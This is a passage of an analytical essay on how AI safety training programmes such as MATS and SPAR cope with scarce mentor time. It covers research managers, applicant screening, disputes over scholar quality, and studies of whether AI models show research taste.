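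More money for employers may not quickly ease the shortage of supervisors either. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that Timaeus, a research organisation founded by MATS alumni, merged with another called Resolution and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its largest AI safety grant. A grant that size can pay for many junior researchers, but it can't quickly create the experienced ones needed to supervise them. If the new organisation recruits its senior staff from the rest of the field, other employers will have fewer supervisors.

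## Can mentor time be stretched without worse training?

When experienced researchers are short of time, a programme can hand parts of their work to other people. MATS has done this most directly with its research managers.

### What research managers save

MATS used to offer scholars optional sessions on planning, productivity and careers. The staff who ran them rarely met the mentors, and two scholars with the same mentor might see different staff, which made it hard to spot problems the scholars shared. In autumn 2023, MATS tried a different arrangement with one mentor, the Anthropic researcher Ethan Perez. An employee met each of his scholars every week and asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez. The employee summarized the answers for him in a weekly report. Rocket and colleagues quote Perez as saying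 that the reports gave him "almost all of the value" of his own check-ins, and MATS adopted the arrangement for Winter 2023-24.

At the end of that cohort, MATS asked mentors and scholars what research management had been worth to them:

| | Mentors | Scholars |
|---|---|---|
| Productive hours gained over ten weeks, median | 4 | 10 |
| Productive hours gained over ten weeks, mean | 8.9 | 21 |
| Grant they would have accepted instead, median | $3,000 | $1,000 |
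| Extra work accomplished, median | 10% | 10% |

These are people's own guesses about what would have happened without a research manager, and MATS had no control group to check them against.

Even at face value, the time savings are modest. Together, the mentors saved about 130 hours. At 20 hours per scholar, the median that winter, that would be enough to mentor six or seven more people, or a tenth of the cohort, if mentors had spent all of it on mentoring. The median mentor saved four hours, a fifth of the time needed to mentor one scholar.

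Research managers may have done more to add support than to save mentors time. When MATS asked mentors whether they would have put in the extra time themselves, 57% said "probably not", which means many scholars would have gone without that support. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager passed on scholars' feedback. The change probably improved the mentoring but would have taken more of the mentor's time.

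The savings could matter more in a better-funded cohort. Most mentors that winter had fewer scholars than they had asked for, so the hours they saved could not create extra places. Mentors can probably hand over only part of their work, though, since 40% of those with a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience.

### Choosing scholars with less of the mentor's time

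Mentors also spend time finding out who is worth mentoring. Nanda does much of this in a group. Before Winter 2023-24, his 30 trainees spent three weeks watching him do research live, attending lectures, discussing papers and programming in pairs. They then worked on a research project in pairs for two weeks, and he picked his 10 scholars mainly on how that went. A lecture takes him as long for 30 people as for 10, and he sees how people do research before he commits to them for months. The 20 who aren't picked spend five weeks without getting a place, though they do learn something. Rocket and colleagues note that many other people audited the training with no chance of a place.

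Screening by programme staff can also save mentors time, but MATS's first attempt worked badly. In Winter 2023-24, MATS hired CodeSignal to test applicants' programming, but could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Mentors therefore had to read every application to decide who should take the test.

By Summer 2026, MATS was using a language model to reject applicants who clearly fell short and to grade the rest. On the empirical track, research skills made up half of the grade, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. *MATS fellow selection* says that about 600 of roughly 2,200 applicants went on to the streams, although the admissions count quoted earlier gives 804. If the higher number is right, about 1,400 applications never reached a mentor. If each would have taken a mentor ten minutes to review, the screening saved about 230 hours of mentor time. That is just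 under two hours per offer, compared with about 24 hours to mentor one fellow for 12 weeks.

*MATS fellow selection* and its companion pages warrant some caution. They are dated 10 May 2026 but name no author or publisher. Whoever wrote them had MATS's internal records, including mentors' ratings of scholars, and was advising on selection for Autumn 2026. The most likely author is someone working for MATS, but that is a guess.

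They found that when one admitted applicant was compared with one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher programming test score 70% to 78% of the time. Among the people MATS admitted, however, scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* checks this in three cohorts, from Winter 2024-25 to Winter 2026, and *MATS fellow selection* reports that the pattern held.

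The test may still be useful, because mentors rate only the people who got in. Those admitted with a poor score probably had other strengths, which would hide the advantage of being a good programmer. Other application data did not predict the ratings well either. Together they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the three cohorts, with 55 to 67 scholars in each. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that applications can at best identify people who are unlikely to succeed, and that ranking the strongest applicants is largely guesswork.

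A test of research taste predicted rankings only slightly better than chance. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants for Summer 2026 who assessed an invented research direction. Streams ranked 47% of those with the top grade and 12% of those with the bottom one, but overall the test was about as weak a predictor as the application grade. MATS caught 24 applicants misusing AI tools, and they averaged 64.2, almost the same as the top group's 64.4, so a programme that can't catch such applicants will learn little from the test.

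Central screening can spare mentors the weakest applications, then, but they still have to choose among the rest themselves.

### Remote and part-time programmes

Each place in SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, costs much less. The program is remote, pays no stipend, and can be done alongside a job or degree. In November 2025, Kidd put its latest intake at about 300, roughly three times the size of a MATS cohort.

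Kidd also said he would bet that SPAR participants had significantly less research impact on average. He runs a rival programme, but he may well be right. Lower impact would not show that the format trains people worse, though, because MATS is more selective and its scholars work full time. Kidd acknowledged there could be plenty of such confounders and suggested tracking the graduates of several programmes over time. Such a study would be informative only if it compared people who were equally strong when they applied.

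Online meetings take as much of a mentor's time as meetings in person. SPAR's format mainly saves money, and it opens mentoring to researchers who couldn't spend three months near their scholars. A part-time participant may need fewer meetings each week but gets less done between them, so a mentor could spend more time per finished project.

### Newer researchers and alumni as mentors

A programme can also accept less experienced mentors. Most of the Winter 2023-24 mentors were new to MATS, and two of them, Jesse Hoogland and Jessica Rumbelow, had been MATS scholars a year earlier. According to Kidd, Nanda had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him. But people tend to remember the choices that worked out, and MATS has not said how its new mentors did as a group.

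MATS also does not appear to have published how many of its alumni have become mentors, or how long it usually took them. Even a small share would make a difference. If each mentor takes two scholars in each of two cohorts a year, and one scholar in ten eventually becomes a mentor, ten mentors would produce four new ones a year. However, alumni who are ready to mentor are also the people employers want as supervisors.

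Mentors' experience does seem to matter to scholars. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) responded. MATS reported that the less valuable mentors generally had very little time for their scholars or less experience of mentoring, but it gave no figures for either group.

Less experienced people can take on parts of a mentor's job. For example, ten alumni graded the research plans in Winter 2023-24. One scholar from that cohort valued the mentor's advice on which research directions to pursue but learned programming and model training from the mentor's more junior collaborator.

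### Do scholars learn less from a busy mentor?

In the 2024 alumni survey, 72% said that mentorship was a significant part of the value of MATS or the most valuable part, and 82% said the same of their fellow scholars. Most of these alumni came from cohorts with 3.4 to 4.4 scholars per mentor, so most of them got a lot out of mentorship even when mentors had several scholars each. They might have got more out of it if each mentor had had fewer scholars.

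Scholars get a lot of value from their peers, and a larger cohort has more of them, which helps when stretching mentor time. One scholar in Winter 2023-24 thought their mentor was probably not involved enough, but still got sufficient guidance from another scholar, a research manager and conversations with the rest of the cohort. This works only if the other scholars are good, and at MATS the mentors choose the scholars.

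Mentors' ratings of their scholars might show whether closer attention helps. *MATS fellow selection* reports that the average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts from Summer 2024 to Winter 2026. Over the same period, the number of scholars per mentor fell from about 2.3 to 1.7 or less. If having fewer scholars let mentors train each one much better, the ratings should perhaps have risen.

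But these ratings could easily miss a real improvement. The mentors changed from one cohort to the next, and a new mentor may use a different standard for a 7. Mentors also scored scholars separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in those scores. A scholar who improved a lot in one area might hardly change the average.

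### Has the quality of scholars fallen?

Some people who know MATS well think its scholars have got worse. In November 2025, Oliver Habryka wrote in the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders* that the median participant's quality had "gone down continuously for the last few cohorts". Habryka heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and the Berkeley campus where MATS held its Winter 2023-24 programme. He said half of the participants finished unable to explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival.

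Kidd had claimed the opposite, that the bar had risen with every programme for four years. He pointed out that the acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in Summer 2022 to 4.3% in Summer 2025, and said mentor ratings, job placements and programming scores had consistently improved. He also rejected Habryka's claim about half of the participants.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence, since it depends on how many people apply as well as how good the successful ones are. Habryka even thought it supported his side, because as MATS becomes more prestigious, more people have a reason to work out what its selectors want and imitate it. The mentor ratings don't clearly support Kidd either, because *MATS fellow selection* later found them flat from Summer 2024 onwards. Kidd may have been thinking of earlier cohorts, or of ratings for technical skill alone.

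Much of the disagreement is about what makes a good scholar. Kidd agreed that mentors increasingly want people who can carry out machine learning research, and he was happy for scholars to spend more time on experiments and less on strategy documents. Habryka cares little about extra machine learning skill and worries about recruiting people who don't care deeply about the danger from AI. Scholars could therefore have improved by Kidd's standard while getting worse by Habryka's.

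Someone who attended MATS in both Summer 2023 and Summer 2025 guessed that the quality of participants had gone down slightly. They remembered both more impressive people and more very incompetent ones in the earlier cohort. If that is typical, MATS has become better at avoiding weak applicants and worse at finding exceptional ones. That could be a poor trade if a few researchers produce most of the field's progress.

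Even if Habryka is right, overstretched mentors are an unlikely cause, because the number of scholars per mentor was falling. Growth is a more likely cause. Another commenter guessed that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and that most of them had already applied.

A commenter also complained that MATS had replaced mentors working on the real problems with mentors working on easy ones. Kidd replied that the commenter, whom he called Jeremy, had two particular mentors in mind. He said that both did important research and that MATS had made the hard decision to drop them after hearing from its advisers and past scholars. Jeremy confirmed that he meant those two and admitted that he didn't know the details. He also called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation he had encountered. But he still thought that most of the field had its priorities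 wrong, and that MATS could not excuse its choices by deferring to a committee. Outsiders can't fully judge that committee because MATS promised not to name its advisers without their consent, as Kidd explains in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*.

The choice of problems matters because some take more mentoring than others. Another MATS mentor said that most projects at a recent poster session looked shallow, and that scholars' careers benefit most from work with visible results. Contained experiments probably also suit an hour of supervision a week better than open-ended theoretical questions. A programme that gives each mentor more scholars may therefore get more contained experiments, even if nobody thinks they are the most important work.

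### Could AI do part of the mentoring?

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected AI to make senior judgement more valuable. Most of the technical organisations thought that within two years, people who can open new lines of research would be more valuable because AI would run more of the day-to-day experiments. If they are right, AI could answer technical questions for mentors, but mentors would still have to teach research taste, the hardest part of the job.

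Whether AI models themselves have such taste depends on what they have to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. A model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points, and includes only scores that the researchers felt strongly confident about. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about ten percentage points. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol did little better than guessing, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

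The human figure reflects discussion between the researchers, who agreed only 53% of the time before they talked to each other. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and another objected that the models had no chance to discuss the proposals. A co-author accepted that a fairer conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked it over. The low initial agreement also casts some doubt on Gleave's view that an experienced mentor should have an immediate sense of how promising an idea is, although mentors may do better on ideas close to their own work.

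AI does far better when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

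*Automated alignment researchers* (2026) describes something similar in safety research. AI agents worked on ten well-understood failures in AI models, with benchmarks to measure their progress. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve the results.

These studies test whether a model can judge or do research, not whether a newcomer who works with it learns to do the same. A scholar who lets a model design every experiment may finish a better project but learn less. A programme could investigate this by giving some scholars AI feedback between meetings and others more time with their mentor, then testing what both groups can do without help.

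For now, a scholar could discuss experiments with a model every day and save the weekly hour with the mentor for deciding what to work on. That might let a mentor take more scholars. But employers rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they trust, so the mentor would still have to know each scholar well enough to write one.
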